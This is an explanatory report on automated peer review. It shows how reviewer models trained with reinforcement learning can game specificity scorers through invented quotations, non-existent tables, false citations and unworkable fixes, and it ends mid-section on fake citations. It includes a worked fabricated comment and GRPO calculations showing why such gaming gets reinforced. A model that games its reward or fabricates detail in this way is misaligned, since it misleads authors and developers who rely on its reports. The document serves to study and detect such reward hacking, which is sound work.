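# How automated peer reviewers can game specificity scores with invented quotations, false references and empty fixes, and how to check for it

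## How are review comments scored for specificity, and how do the scores train a model?

Automated peer review is the use of language models, called reviewer models, to write or help write the reports in which scientists assess one another's papers. Each report is made up of review comments, which are self-contained criticisms, questions or suggestions. Reviewer models have a reputation for generic comments and too much praise. Several groups have tried to fix this with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Part of the score often comes from a specificity scorer, which is any rule or model that rates how specific, grounded or actionable a single comment is. Because such a scorer gives detailed comments higher scores, a model can raise its score by inventing a quotation, citing a section that covers something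 else, or proposing an elaborate fix that cannot work.

Suppose a paper reports its main result from a single training run, and two reviewers object. One writes, "The experiments are not convincing." The other writes, "Table 2 shows a gain of 0.4 points from one run; repeat both systems with five random seeds and report the standard deviation." Both comments concern the same flaw, but only the second explains where it is and how to fix it. Sadallah, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2025), in *The Good, the Bad and the Constructive*, link poor feedback to papers that authors resubmit elsewhere without substantial changes. They also cite venues that ask for the second kind of comment, such as the computer vision conference ICCV, whose guidelines tell reviewers to "be specific". At the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, organisers gave reviewers automatic feedback on their reviews, and authors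 preferred the revised versions in 89% of cases.

### The qualities and their scales

Sadallah and colleagues turned these wishes into scores. Their dataset, RevUtil, contains 1,430 review comments from machine learning and natural language processing conferences, each labeled by three annotators.

Actionability is how clearly a comment tells the authors what to do and how. The action can be explicit, or implicit if the authors have to infer it, and it can be concrete or too vague for them to know how to carry it out. Grounding is how well the authors can identify the part of the paper that the comment concerns, and specificity is how clearly the comment states what is wrong there. The two share one scale, which this report calls "grounding". Verifiability is how well a comment supports its claims.

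| Score | Actionability | Grounding and specificity | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No usable action | No identifiable part, no specific problem | A claim with no support |
| 2 | Implicit action, vague instruction | Authors can only guess the part; problem unclear | Some support, but vague or insufficient |
| 3 | Explicit action, vague instruction | Authors can only guess the part; problem clear | Partial support, key elements missing |
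| 4 | Implicit action, concrete instruction | Part clear; problem unclear | Sufficient support, minor gaps |
| 5 | Explicit action, concrete instruction | Part clear; problem clear | Thorough support from reasoning or references |

A comment that merely mentions two relevant baselines gets a 4 for actionability, because the authors can infer exactly what to add, whereas a plain demand to address the lack of novelty gets a 3. The grounding scale gives more weight to locating a problem than to describing it. A comment can be fully grounded without naming a section or table if it discusses something unique enough for the authors to recognise. A fourth rating, helpfulness, is the annotator's overall impression of the other three.

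The word "verifiability" can mislead, because a comment can be scored without opening the paper. A comment earns a high score by supporting its claim with reasons, which may be an argument, common knowledge in the field or a citation. A comment without any claim falls outside the scale. One of the examples at level 4 states that a statistical analysis looks wrong because the reported p-values do not match the usual thresholds. The comment gets this label because it gives a reason, and it would get the same label if the paper contained no p-values. The survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) notes that the scorer trained on these data also takes the comment as input, but not the paper.

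Sadallah and colleagues also had GPT-4o label 100 comments with the full paper in view. Its labels agreed less well with the human ones than when it saw only the comment, except for verifiability, where the paper might help. The team suspects that the long text distracts the model. However, the human labels were also based on the comment alone, so the comparison favoured scoring without the paper.

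Human annotators agreed only moderately on these scales. Their weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61 for actionability, 0.50 for verifiability and 0.44 for grounding. Much of the disagreement about grounding was over indirect references, which some annotators found easier to place than others did.

Later work has nevertheless adopted the scales widely. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026) uses the actionability and grounding scores to compare reviews across venues and years. *CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) puts the scales into a prompt for a judge model, and *ProReviewer* (2026) uses them to rate its own reviews. These measurements therefore probably miss whatever the scales leave out.

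### Three kinds of scorer

The simplest scorers are rules that count surface features, such as mentions of tables and sections, required headings, or words that a review shares with another text. *ActReview* (2026), a system for generating actionable reviews, includes a formula that does this. One rule in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives credit for the share of required headings present, then adds half a point if the review is between 2,000 and 10,000 characters long and subtracts half a point otherwise. Rules take little computation and give the same review the same score every time, but they don't assess meaning. Su and colleagues note that a review can copy the vocabulary of a reference text, argue the opposite and still score well on word-overlap measures.

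A judge model is a language model that scores another model's output, usually with a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. A general rubric, like the scales above, applies the same criteria to every paper. Developers can write the rubric into a prompt for a large model or train a smaller model to apply it. Sadallah and colleagues measured how well each approach agreed with human annotators. GPT-4o, given the definitions but no examples, reached a kappa of 0.40 for actionability and 0.52 for grounding. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a far smaller open model, reached 0.51 and 0.53 after training on comments that GPT-4o had labelled with the help of examples. Prometheus-2, a model built to judge texts against stated criteria, reached only 0.08 and 0.12.

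The remaining kind of scorer is a judge model with a rubric written for one paper. For the paper in the example above, a criterion might be "points out that the result in Table 2 comes from a single run". The rubric gives the judge knowledge of the paper, but only on the points its writer included. Either type of rubric can contain a hard constraint, a criterion that sets the whole reward to zero if violated. *ActReview* uses such constraints and freezes its rubric before training so that the standard stays the same while the model learns.

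### From scores to an updated model

Sadallah and colleagues expected that their labels could be used as a training reward as well as a measurement. Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns the form and tone of reviews by reproducing examples. In *REMOR*, Taechoyotin and Acuna (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 1,700 conference reviews, chosen because they scored in the top tenth on the reward used later in training. In *ReviewRL*, Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025) found that without this step, their model rated nearly every paper about 6. Su and colleagues skipped fine-tuning because published reviews don't record the literature searches they wanted their model to learn.

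Next, the model writes several reviews of the same paper, which differ because generation involves random choices. REMOR samples four at a time, and ReviewRL and ActReview sample eight. The scorer then gives each review a numerical score, called its reward.

The last step is the update. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the training method behind REMOR and several other reviewer models, each review receives an "advantage" that compares it with the rest of its group:

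advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four reviews earn rewards of 2, 3, 3 and 4, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation about 0.71, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Training then makes the wording of the last review more probable and the wording of the first less probable, within a limit on how far one update can move the model. Over many papers, the model learns to produce more of whatever tends to distinguish high-reward reviews from low-reward ones.

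Because of the division, rewards of 3.00, 3.01, 3.01 and 3.02 give exactly the same advantages as 2, 3, 3 and 4. When the reviews in a group are otherwise about equal, a tiny bonus for one more table number can therefore decide which of them the training reinforces. Some variants, including the one in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), drop the division. GRPO originally also included a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, but some recent projects leave it out.

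The formula does not refer to the paper under review. The model reads the paper to write its comments, but whether they are true can affect the update only if part of the reward depends on it.

### What the rewards of reviewer models contain

*Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, a survey by Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), lists REMOR, ReviewRL and REM-CTX among the reviewer models trained by reinforcement learning. These models' rewards differ considerably in how much they account for whether a comment is true.

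REMOR's reward has nine parts. For eight of them, a classifier checks each sentence of the review for a feature such as criticism, praise, an example, a remark on methods, or a suggestion and solution, and the score is the share of sentences that contain it. This method is between a judge model and a counting rule. The ninth part is METEOR, a measure of word overlap from machine translation, which here compares the review with the manuscript. Taechoyotin and Acuna trained one version with equal weights and another with weights fitted to human votes between pairs of reviews. In the second version, METEOR had 8.67 of the 9 points of weight.

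No term in REMOR's reward checks whether a claim is true. Only the METEOR term compares the review with the paper, and a false sentence built from the paper's vocabulary can score as well on it as a true one. A suggestion counts whether or not it would work. The trained models earned more than twice the average reward of human reviews, but this was the same reward used to train them. Taechoyotin and Acuna write that experts should still confirm the result in a blinded evaluation.

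ReviewRL comes closer. Half of its reward follows rules: how near the model's rating of the paper lies to the average human rating, and whether the output has the required parts. On its own, the rating reward led to generic reviews, so Zeng and colleagues gave the other half to a judge model. The judge receives text from the paper, the new review and a reference review, and must name the better of the two reviews, with no ties. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0. (By default the system learns with Reinforce++, another reinforcement learning algorithm; Zeng and colleagues tried GRPO for comparison and found similar accuracy in the ratings.)

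The judge's instructions in ReviewRL list six criteria, of which factual accuracy is the first and level of detail and specificity is the third. This should favour true claims in general, but the judge does not have to check any particular claim against a passage. The judge also gives a single verdict based on all six criteria, so a review with an invented detail might lose on accuracy and gain on specificity, and the reward would not show which had happened.

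REM-CTX, the successor to REMOR, does check individual sentences, though not against the paper's text. It keeps the nine earlier parts, adds a small reward for writing out reasoning before the review, and introduces two "correspondence" terms (Taechoyotin and Acuna, 2026). For the first, a commercial language model describes the paper's figures, and a classifier picks out the review sentences that discuss figures and decides whether each agrees with the description. The reward is the share that agree, or zero if the review never mentions a figure. The second term does the same with a machine-written assessment of the paper's novelty, based on a search for similar articles.

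A false claim about a figure can therefore lower the reward, unlike in REMOR. However, a mistake in the description can make the check wrong, and the classifiers have weighted F1 scores (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) of only 0.69 and 0.66. The two new terms contribute at most 1 point each, compared with up to 9 for the older parts. The new terms don't cover claims about the method, the proofs or the numbers in a table unless those claims also concern a figure or novelty.

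Taechoyotin and Acuna conclude that each new term improves its own target, but their comparison does not support this. Agreement with the novelty assessment was 0.56 with both terms and 0.58 with neither. Agreement with the figure descriptions was 0.56 with the figure term alone and 0.58 with the novelty term alone.

Su and colleagues show that training can include a strict factual check when there is a record to check against. Their system deducts a full point if a review cites any outside article that does not appear in the log of the model's searches. On this measure, where higher is better, the model scored −0.82 before training and 0.86 after. The rule does not cover statements about the paper under review.

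### Reward hacking

Developers want comments that are true and useful to authors, but the reward they can compute is only a score that stands in for those qualities. Reward hacking is earning a high score on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) similarly describes it as exploiting weaknesses in the reward to score highly without a real gain in quality. The term doesn't imply intent, so a model that invents table numbers because such comments scored well has hacked its reward even if it has nothing like a plan to deceive.

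REMOR is a mild example from reviewer models themselves. The version that weighted METEOR heavily scored highest on the reward fitted to human votes, but Taechoyotin and Acuna found its reviews too long, redundant and hard to follow as a whole, which they blame on the METEOR term. They judged this by reading sample reviews, without counting the problems, which involved padding rather than fabrication.

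*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which doesn't study peer review, trained models with GRPO against an automatic checker that sometimes accepted wrong answers. In one experiment, the checker's acceptance rate on test problems rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five repetitions showed the same pattern, and each needed only 320 sampled responses. More than half of the accepted answers were already wrong before GRPO began, so the experiment shows how fast this kind of training can spread an exploit that a model already has, but not whether a model would find one on its own.

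## Why can invented detail earn a high specificity score?

Many specificity scorers measure only how specific a comment is, and a specific comment can be false. Checking whether it is true requires the paper, the right passage and some judgment about what the passage means, whereas a rule can count surface features without any of these.

### A formula that counts references, acronyms and numbers

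The *ActReview* team wrote a formula of this kind:

Spec = L + 0.5T + 0.3Q

L is how many times a text refers to a place in the paper, such as "Section 3", "Figure 2" or "Equation 4". T is how many different terms in capital letters the text contains, which the program finds by looking for two or more capitals in a row. Q is how many numbers it contains, including percentages. The team used the formula only to evaluate finished models, not as the training reward.

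Suppose a paper has six sections and four tables, and its authors call their method robust after testing it on one dataset. An honest reviewer might write:

> The robustness claim in Section 4 rests on a single dataset; add a second or narrow the claim.

This comment refers to one place and contains no acronyms. If the 4 in "Section 4" doesn't also count as a number, the score is 1.0. A reviewer model might instead write:

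> Section 7.2 says "accuracy falls 14.3% on OOD data", but Table 9 gives 91.2%. Rerun with a learning rate of 0.00003 and 5 seeds, and report the confidence interval.

(OOD stands for "out of distribution", LR for "learning rate" and CI for "confidence interval".) The paper has no Section 7.2 and no Table 9, and the quoted words appear nowhere in it. The complaint would make little sense even if they did, because a fall of 14.3% and an accuracy of 91.2% don't contradict each other. The formula gives it 4.7 points:

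| Feature | Found in the comment | Points |
|---|---|---|
| References to places | Section 7.2, Table 9 | 2 × 1.0 = 2.0 |
| Different terms in capitals | OOD, LR, CI | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 |
| Numbers | 14.3%, 91.2%, 0.00003, 5 | 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 |
| Total | | 4.7 |

If the digits in section and table references also counted as numbers, the scores would be 1.3 and 5.3, and the gap would be about the same.

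A true comment with the same ingredients would also earn 4.7, so the formula gives no extra credit for falsehood. But a true comment is harder to write, because the paper has to contain a suitable table and a telling number, and the model has to find them. A model that invents its details can write an equally dense comment about any paper.

An honest reviewer is at a particular disadvantage when the flaw is an omission. "The paper never compares the method with a simple linear baseline" may be the most important comment in a review, yet it scores 0 because the reviewer can't cite a table for a comparison the paper doesn't include.

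The formula also has gaps unrelated to invention. It counts each capitalised term only once but counts every mention of a reference or number, so mentioning Table 9 again earns another point. "THE PROOF IS WRONG" scores 2.0, twice as much as the honest comment about Section 4, because it contains four different words in capitals.

### The same formula as a training reward

Suppose a developer used this formula as the entire reward in GRPO, with groups of eight outputs as in *ActReview*. In one group, seven honest comments score 1.0 each and the invented comment scores 4.7.

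The group mean is (7 × 1.0 + 4.7) / 8 = 1.4625, and the standard deviation is about 1.224. The invented comment has an advantage of (4.7 − 1.4625) / 1.224, or about 2.65, while each honest comment has an advantage of about −0.38. Training makes the invented comment more likely and the honest ones slightly less likely.

The advantage of 2.65 is the square root of 7, and it doesn't depend on how far the invented comment scores above the honest ones. If the gap is g, the mean is g/8 above the honest score, so the invented comment is 7g/8 above the mean. The standard deviation is √7 × g/8. Dividing 7g/8 by the standard deviation cancels g and leaves √7, which is the largest advantage any output in a group of eight can have.

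Real honest comments would not all get the same score. If the seven scored 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 1, 1.5 and 1.5, the invented comment's advantage would be 2.54, still close to the maximum.

An invented comment's advantage shrinks as more of the group is invented. If k of the eight comments are invented and share one score, and the rest are honest and share a lower one, each invented comment has an advantage of √((8 − k)/k). With four of each, the advantages are +1 for invented comments and −1 for honest ones. With seven invented comments, each has an advantage of only 0.38, but the one honest comment has an advantage of −2.65. If all eight are invented, every advantage is zero and GRPO doesn't push the model back towards honesty. If none is invented, GRPO doesn't push the model towards invention either, since it can only reinforce what the model already writes.

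### Surface scores and human ratings of accuracy

*ActReview* reports human judgments of accuracy that can be compared with the formula. Two annotators with peer-review experience compared the final model's outputs with those of other systems on 200 cases. They could see text from the paper under review and were instructed to penalise invented content. A win counted as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, so an average of 50% means the two systems were level.

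Against GPT-5.1, the final model's win rate for technical accuracy was 49.6% on claims about weaknesses and 51.3% on suggested revisions. Its claims, however, scored nearly twice as high on the specificity formula, at 0.57 against 0.31. The annotators also preferred its claims for specificity and grounding, with a win rate of 55.8%. The extra detail was associated with better specificity ratings but with no visible difference in accuracy.

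One of the other systems in the comparison comes from *RbtAct* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which uses authors' replies to reviews as a training signal. In the table below, a higher win rate for the *ActReview* model means that the annotators found the other system's claims less accurate.

| Other system | Specificity of its claims, by formula | Win rate of the *ActReview* model on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
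| GPT-5.1 | 0.31 | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.27 | 50.1% |
| Model of Wu and colleagues | 0.36 | 64.4% |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 0.10 | 69.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.20 | 69.8% |
| DeepReviewer-14B | 0.39 | 76.2% |

DeepReviewer-14B, a model trained to write full reviews, has the highest surface specificity score of the six systems and the lowest accuracy. Across the six, surface specificity and accuracy have almost no rank correlation (about −0.09). Six systems are too few for a firm estimate, and the surface scores come from all 1,000 test cases, not just the 200 that the annotators saw.

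During reinforcement learning, the average surface score of the *ActReview* model's claims also fell from 0.96 to 0.57, while the score from rubrics written for each test case rose from 0.59 to 0.65. The drop in surface specificity therefore doesn't show that the claims got worse, and it is unsurprising because the model's reward didn't include the surface-score formula. *ActReview* lists specificity among the improvements from reinforcement learning, but its results table shows a gain only over the best outside system, which scored 0.39.

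Changing the training text had a much larger effect. The team had GPT-5.4 rewrite real review comments, with the authors' replies as a guide, so that each revision suggestion spelled out what to change, where and how. Fine-tuning on the rewritten comments instead of the originals raised the surface score from 0.27 to 0.96 for claims and from 0.05 to 3.31 for the evidence given with suggestions. Much of the increase for evidence may come from format, because the program scores only a separate evidence section. Two outside systems, DeepReviewer-14B and OpenReviewer-8B, score exactly 0.00 for evidence, probably because their outputs don't have that section.

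The formula gave similar scores to two versions of the model that differed in a more important way, which was how often they made claims the paper did not support. The team trained one version on selected passages and the other on full papers. Their claims scored 0.96 and 1.00, and their evidence scored 3.30 and 3.37. Annotators then examined both versions on 50 cases that required an understanding of the whole paper. They found unsupported claims in 22% of outputs from the version trained on passages and in 14% from the version trained on full papers. The difference is only four outputs, so it could be chance, but a specificity score would need to detect these errors to stand in for accuracy.

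One comment from the final model refers to a real place in a paper but is still wrong. The team asked the model to look for formatting problems in a reinforcement learning paper in which GPT-5.4 had found none. The model complained that the results in Table 7 lacked consistent axis labels. The paper has a Table 7, but tables don't have axes. The formula gives this comment one point for its reference, the same as it gives the honest comment about Section 4.

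### Counting references in whole reviews

*PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues, 2026) also uses a count of this kind. It compares human reviews of 1,000 conference papers with 11,000 reviews written by five language models. One of its measures of specificity is how often a review mentions a figure, table, section, equation, theorem, page or similar element. A program finds these mentions by matching text patterns.

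| Reviewer | References per review | Average length in words | References per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2.26 | 532 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5 | 2.47 | 1,449 | 1.7 |
| OpenReviewer | 2.77 | 678 | 4.1 |
| Qwen | 4.96 | 1,120 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek | 0.84 | 637 | 1.3 |
| Gemma | 0.74 | 898 | 0.8 |

Qwen's reviews contain more than twice as many references as human reviews, but they are also about twice as long. Qwen and the human reviewers give nearly the same number of references per 1,000 words (the last column, calculated by dividing the averages). GPT-5 matches the human count per review only because its reviews are much longer.

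These counts show how often a reviewer refers to the paper, but a mention of Table 9 adds one even if the paper has no Table 9. Żurawicki and colleagues checked citations of outside work more strictly, by looking them up in bibliographic databases. Of the models, only OpenReviewer produced any citations in a standard format, and the lookup confirmed 33% of those citations. It confirmed just 35% of the citations in human reviews, which suggests that it misses many genuine sources.

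With longer instructions, the same models reviewing the same papers made between 1.2 and 5.5 times as many references. Qwen's average rose from 2.57 to 4.96. Some of the added references may reflect closer engagement with the paper, but the count would also rise if the instructions had only led the model to mention tables more often.

Reference counts also correlate with scores from a more sophisticated scorer. Żurawicki and colleagues ran the scorer trained on the RevUtil data on reviews from 2025. This scorer is given a comment without the paper. The number of references correlated with the grounding score at 0.39 for machine-written reviews and 0.30 for human ones, and more weakly with the scores for actionability, helpfulness and verifiability.

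Machine-written reviews with no references averaged 2.38 on the five-point grounding scale, and those with more than five averaged 3.31. Human reviews with similar numbers of references scored lower, rising from 1.94 to 2.77. Żurawicki and colleagues warn that the scorer may reward the language of referencing, whether or not the reviewer has engaged with the paper.

These correlations aren't conclusive, because a reviewer who names a table may also describe the problem more clearly. A direct test would be to replace a true table number in a comment with a false one and score both versions. A scorer given only the comment can't tell which number is right, so any difference between the scores would be noise.

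### Rubrics that ask for a detailed plan

Judge models do more than count the parts of a comment, but if a rubric describes a good comment mainly by its parts, a reviewer model can still satisfy the rubric by including them.

The rubric of Wu and colleagues grades comments from 1 to 5. For actionability, the top grade goes to a short plan with steps, locations in the paper, parameters or tests, and the outcome that would resolve the issue. The next grade down is for "clear, feasible steps" with some parameters or success criteria. A judge would presumably expect a top-grade plan to be feasible too, but the description of that grade doesn't require it. The invented comment about Table 9 already has steps, locations and parameters, and one more invented clause could supply the outcome.

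The rubric's specificity scale has the same weakness. Its top grade requires precise passages or numbers and exact names of variables or metrics, but doesn't require them to be correct. Correctness falls under a separate quality, groundedness, whose lowest grade covers comments that are speculative, incorrect or contradicted by the paper. A fabricated comment could therefore score well on actionability and specificity but badly on groundedness. A developer who averaged the three scores would partly hide the low groundedness score, and one who trained on actionability alone would ignore it.

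One sample comment in *RbtAct* shows how easily a detailed plan can be mistaken for a sound one. It calls for the authors to retrain their model "under a fixed seed with three independent trials" and to report the mean and standard deviation in Table 3. The seed determines the random choices made in training, so three runs with the same seed should give nearly the same result, and their standard deviation would reveal little about how much results vary. The intended request may have been for three different seeds, each recorded, but an author who followed the comment literally would waste two training runs. Wu and colleagues present it as more actionable than a rival comment because it specifies the factors to remove, the number of runs and the table to update.

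They also acknowledge that their model can make precise but infeasible suggestions, and that their set-up doesn't rigorously check suggestions against the manuscript, code or data. In their human evaluation, the model had the highest average for actionability (3.46, against 3.38 for GPT-5-chat), but GPT-5-chat scored higher for groundedness (4.35 against 4.30). Both differences are small, and the one in actionability was not statistically significant.

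### Do judge models notice invented detail?

A judge can rate a text higher because it includes a reference, whether or not the reference is genuine. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this authority bias, which means giving a statement more credibility because it appeals to an authority, regardless of the evidence. Ye, Wang and colleagues designed a test for it in ordinary question answering.

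The test uses 150 samples in which a judge model chooses the better of two answers. Another language model then invents a plausible book citation, with author, year and page, and adds it to one of the two answers. The answer's content stays the same, so the verdict should too. In one illustration, the false statement that 3.11 is greater than 3.8 cites a page of an imaginary mathematics textbook. The test measures the robustness rate, the share of verdicts that don't change.

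Ye and colleagues tested six judge models for twelve kinds of bias and concluded that advanced models do well overall but still show significant biases in some tasks. They also cite earlier experiments in which fabricated citations made judges' verdicts less accurate. The robustness rate alone does not show whether the invented book made a judge's verdict more or less favorable. The test also differs from peer review because the judge cannot look up the book, whereas a developer can give a judge the paper.

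Developers often don't give the judge the full paper. *ActReview* used GPT-5.4 to compare suggestions from different systems and instructed it to penalise references to non-existent sections, figures, tables or experiments. But the prompt template contains only the reviewed paper's title and abstract, the criticism at issue and the two suggestions. An abstract doesn't show whether a paper has a Table 9. The judge can catch an invention that sounds implausible or clashes with the abstract, but it can't check the rest. The judge that helped compute the training reward was given even less of the paper, as its prompt contained only a single rubric requirement and the output.

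GPT-5.4's comparisons nevertheless came close to those of the human annotators, who did have text from the paper. For accuracy of claims, the *ActReview* model's win rate against GPT-5.1 was 48.3% when GPT-5.4 judged and 49.6% when humans did. On a shared set of 200 cases and three rival systems, GPT-5.4's win rates differed from the human ones by 1.8 percentage points on average. This supports using GPT-5.4 to rank systems, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-5.4 detects individual fabrications, because averages can match even when the judges disagree about particular comments. On overall quality, GPT-5.4 and the humans gave the same verdict for 81% of claims and 83% of suggestions.

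Access to the paper should help, but one result suggests that it isn't enough. To find out whether their model was doing more than reusing typical review comments, Wu and colleagues built a simple system that takes a new paper, searches human comments on other papers and returns the closest match on the requested topic, such as experiments or writing, without editing the comment.

The judge, GPT-5-chat, had the new paper's text available and rated these borrowed comments on the same scales as the others:

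| Quality, rated from 1 to 5 | Borrowed comments | Comments by the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Actionability | 3.02 | 3.38 |
| Specificity | 3.45 | 3.71 |
| Groundedness | 3.80 | 4.05 |
| Relevance | 4.48 | 4.82 |
| Helpfulness | 3.39 | 3.74 |

On the groundedness scale, a 4 means that references to specific content support the comment well. Comments about other papers averaged 3.80, while Qwen-3-32B's comments, which were about the right paper, averaged 3.90 in the same evaluation.

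The judge did rate the borrowed comments lower on every quality. Some of them probably applied to the new paper too, since complaints about missing baselines or unclear figures fit many papers. Wu and colleagues didn't design this as a test of fabrication, and they don't report how many borrowed comments named a table or number that was wrong for the new paper. The judge, GPT-5-chat, is a 2025 model, and newer models may score more strictly. Even so, a difference of 0.25 points is small for a change that should often leave a comment referring to experiments the paper doesn't contain.

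A narrower question may work better than a general rating. To build a test set, the *ActReview* team gave GPT-5.4 full papers, including appendices, and asked it to say whether one particular kind of weakness was "present", "absent" or "uncertain" in each. A team member checked 29 of the cases marked "absent" and agreed with 27. The sample is small, and the checker was not independent. But GPT-5.4 had the whole paper and a single thing to look for, whereas GPT-5-chat had to grade five qualities of a comment at once.

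### Forms of fabrication

The weaknesses described above let through several kinds of false or empty detail, and a single comment can combine them:

- A fabricated quotation is text presented as the paper's words that doesn't occur in the paper, such as the sentence about OOD data.
- A non-existent location is a reference to a section, table, page or line that the paper doesn't have, such as Table 9 in a paper with four tables.
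- A wrong location exists but holds something else. An example is a comment that cites Table 3 for the learning rates when Table 3 lists the datasets.
- An invented value is a number or setting that the comment attributes to the paper but that the authors never reported. It may sit beside a correct table reference, which makes it harder to notice.
- A misused passage is genuine and correctly located but doesn't support the criticism built on it. The complaint about a 14.3% fall and a 91.2% accuracy would belong here if both figures were real.
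- A false claim without a quotation or reference misstates what the paper contains. One common version is that the authors omitted an experiment that is in fact in the appendix.
- An invented outside source is an article, dataset or competing method that doesn't exist, or that doesn't contain what the comment attributes to it.
- A pseudo-concrete fix is a suggestion with steps, settings or numbers that is infeasible, invalid or beside the point. The three runs with one fixed seed are an example, if the authors take the instruction literally.

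## Does training on such scores make reviewer models fabricate more?

A literature search found no experiment that trains a reviewer model on a specificity score and counts fabricated quotations before and after. The available evidence comes from reviewer models trained on other rewards and from related tasks, such as answering questions with citations or criticising chatbot answers. It suggests that rewarding unchecked detail would probably produce more invented detail. But models also fabricate without that reward, and no one has measured how much of the fabrication in automated peer review is due to it.

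### The missing experiment

The experiment would train several copies of one fine-tuned reviewer model on the same papers. One copy's reward would include a specificity scorer that isn't given the paper, and another copy's reward would be identical except for leaving out the scorer. At regular intervals, the researchers would have each copy review papers kept out of training, then search those papers for the quotations in its comments. A third copy, with a penalty for quotations that the search can't find, would show whether checking removes the effect. Each reward would need several training runs, because runs differ by chance.

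The researchers would also have to report both the number of fabricated quotations per review and the share of quotations that are fabricated. Suppose a model goes from one quotation per review to four, and 10% are fabricated before and after. Fabricated quotations per review rise from 0.1 to 0.4, so authors have four times as many to deal with, even though each quotation is as reliable as before.

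Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a training set-up that could be adapted for this. They add a known flaw to an otherwise ordinary reward:

reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus is 1 if the output contains a chosen feature and 0 if it doesn't. The team records the bonus and the task score separately, so it can see when a model starts to gain the bonus at the expense of the task. The team used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on instruction-following tasks and health questions. The bonus rewarded certain words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing or self-praise.

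In six of the eight combinations of task and bonus, the model learned to collect the bonus while its ordinary score levelled off or fell. The self-praise bonus did the most damage on health questions, where the trained model scored 36.1 on a benchmark, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus.

None of these features involves invention. A test for fabrication could give the bonus to any comment that contains a quotation or a table number, genuine or not. In the six successful cases, the model began to exploit the feature by step 116 when it was about as common in good answers as in poor ones early in training (odds ratios of 0.91 to 1.09), and at step 301 or later when it was rarer in good answers (0.53 to 0.86). Quotations and table references are probably more common in good review comments than in poor ones, so a reviewer model might start exploiting this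 bonus early. That prediction rests on only six runs, though, all on other tasks.

### Errors in reviewer models before and after training

The closest before-and-after measure of fabrication in a reviewer model is Su and colleagues' citation score. It improved sharply during training, but that training penalized references missing from the search log. Their main results include no run without the penalty, so they don't show how the score would have changed without it.

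The model scored −0.82 before it had any training on reviews, so that training cannot explain the low starting score. Three commercial models with the same search tool also scored below zero, from −0.46 for GPT-5.2 to −0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the flagged references may have been real articles that the models recalled from memory, since the rule counts any reference not in the log as invented.

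The penalty also took longer to work than the simpler parts of the reward. Within about 100 training steps, the model learned to include the required headings and run the right number of searches, but its score for outside references kept improving through nearly the whole run. Su and colleagues still occasionally saw fabricated citations or misattributed claims in their systems' outputs.

*ActReview* offers evidence that reinforcement learning does not by itself make reviewer models less truthful. Two annotators examined 175 outputs from the fine-tuned model and 175 from the same model after reinforcement learning. The outputs were about 50 papers from 2025 and 2026 that the team had kept out of training. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages.

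| Problem | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism that the paper does not support | 4.00% (7) | 2.86% (5) |
| Misunderstanding of the paper's method | 8.57% (15) | 7.43% (13) |
| Evidence in the paper overlooked | 9.14% (16) | 7.43% (13) |
| Any technical error | 29.14% (51) | 28.00% (49) |
| Severe technical error | 9.71% (17) | 6.29% (11) |

Every rate fell, but the differences amount to between two and six outputs, and any of them could be chance.

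The team got firmer evidence from a larger test, in which they asked models for a particular kind of weakness in 360 cases where GPT-5.4 had judged that the paper didn't have it. The correct response was "None". The fine-tuned model invented a weakness in 28.6% of cases (about 103) and the reinforcement-trained one in 21.7% (about 78). Neither had seen an example in training where "None" was correct. GPT-5.1, with instructions on the output format, invented a weakness in 68.6% of cases, and DeepReviewer-14B did so in 87.8%.

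These results don't rule out that specificity rewards increase fabrication, because the *ActReview* reward gave no credit to outputs with invented content and didn't include the surface-specificity formula. Another comparison from the same project suggests that the choice of reward may matter. GPT-5.4 scored the technical accuracy of the reviewer model's claims at 62.1 after fine-tuning alone, 60.0 after reinforcement learning with one rubric for all papers, and 68.5 after reinforcement learning with rubrics written for each case. The drop to 60.0 is small, and GPT-5.4 was not an independent judge because it had also helped compute the rewards.

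### Fake citations in question answering

The closest test of the incentive explanation is a study of citation writing. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked whether language models invent citations because training has favoured answers that look well sourced. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before querying any model.

The study used 900 questions about US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third called for well-known works and a third for real works that few others cite. The remaining third had no correct citation, so any citation given in response was false.

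Twelve checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different stages of training) answered every question. They came from three families of open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Each family had a base model trained only to continue text, a fine-tuned version, a version trained on preferences between answers, and a final release. The training stages after the base model are called post-training. Naboulsi later added three more checkpoints and repeated the analysis on all fifteen.

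Each checkpoint answered under four prompts, and the original twelve checkpoints produced 43,200 answers. A program looked up the citations in bibliographic and legal databases, and a judge model with web access checked those the databases didn't confirm.

#### The rise with post-training

On questions about little-cited works, the estimated chance that an answer contained a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for final releases. With fifteen checkpoints, it rose from 8.1% to 44.8%.

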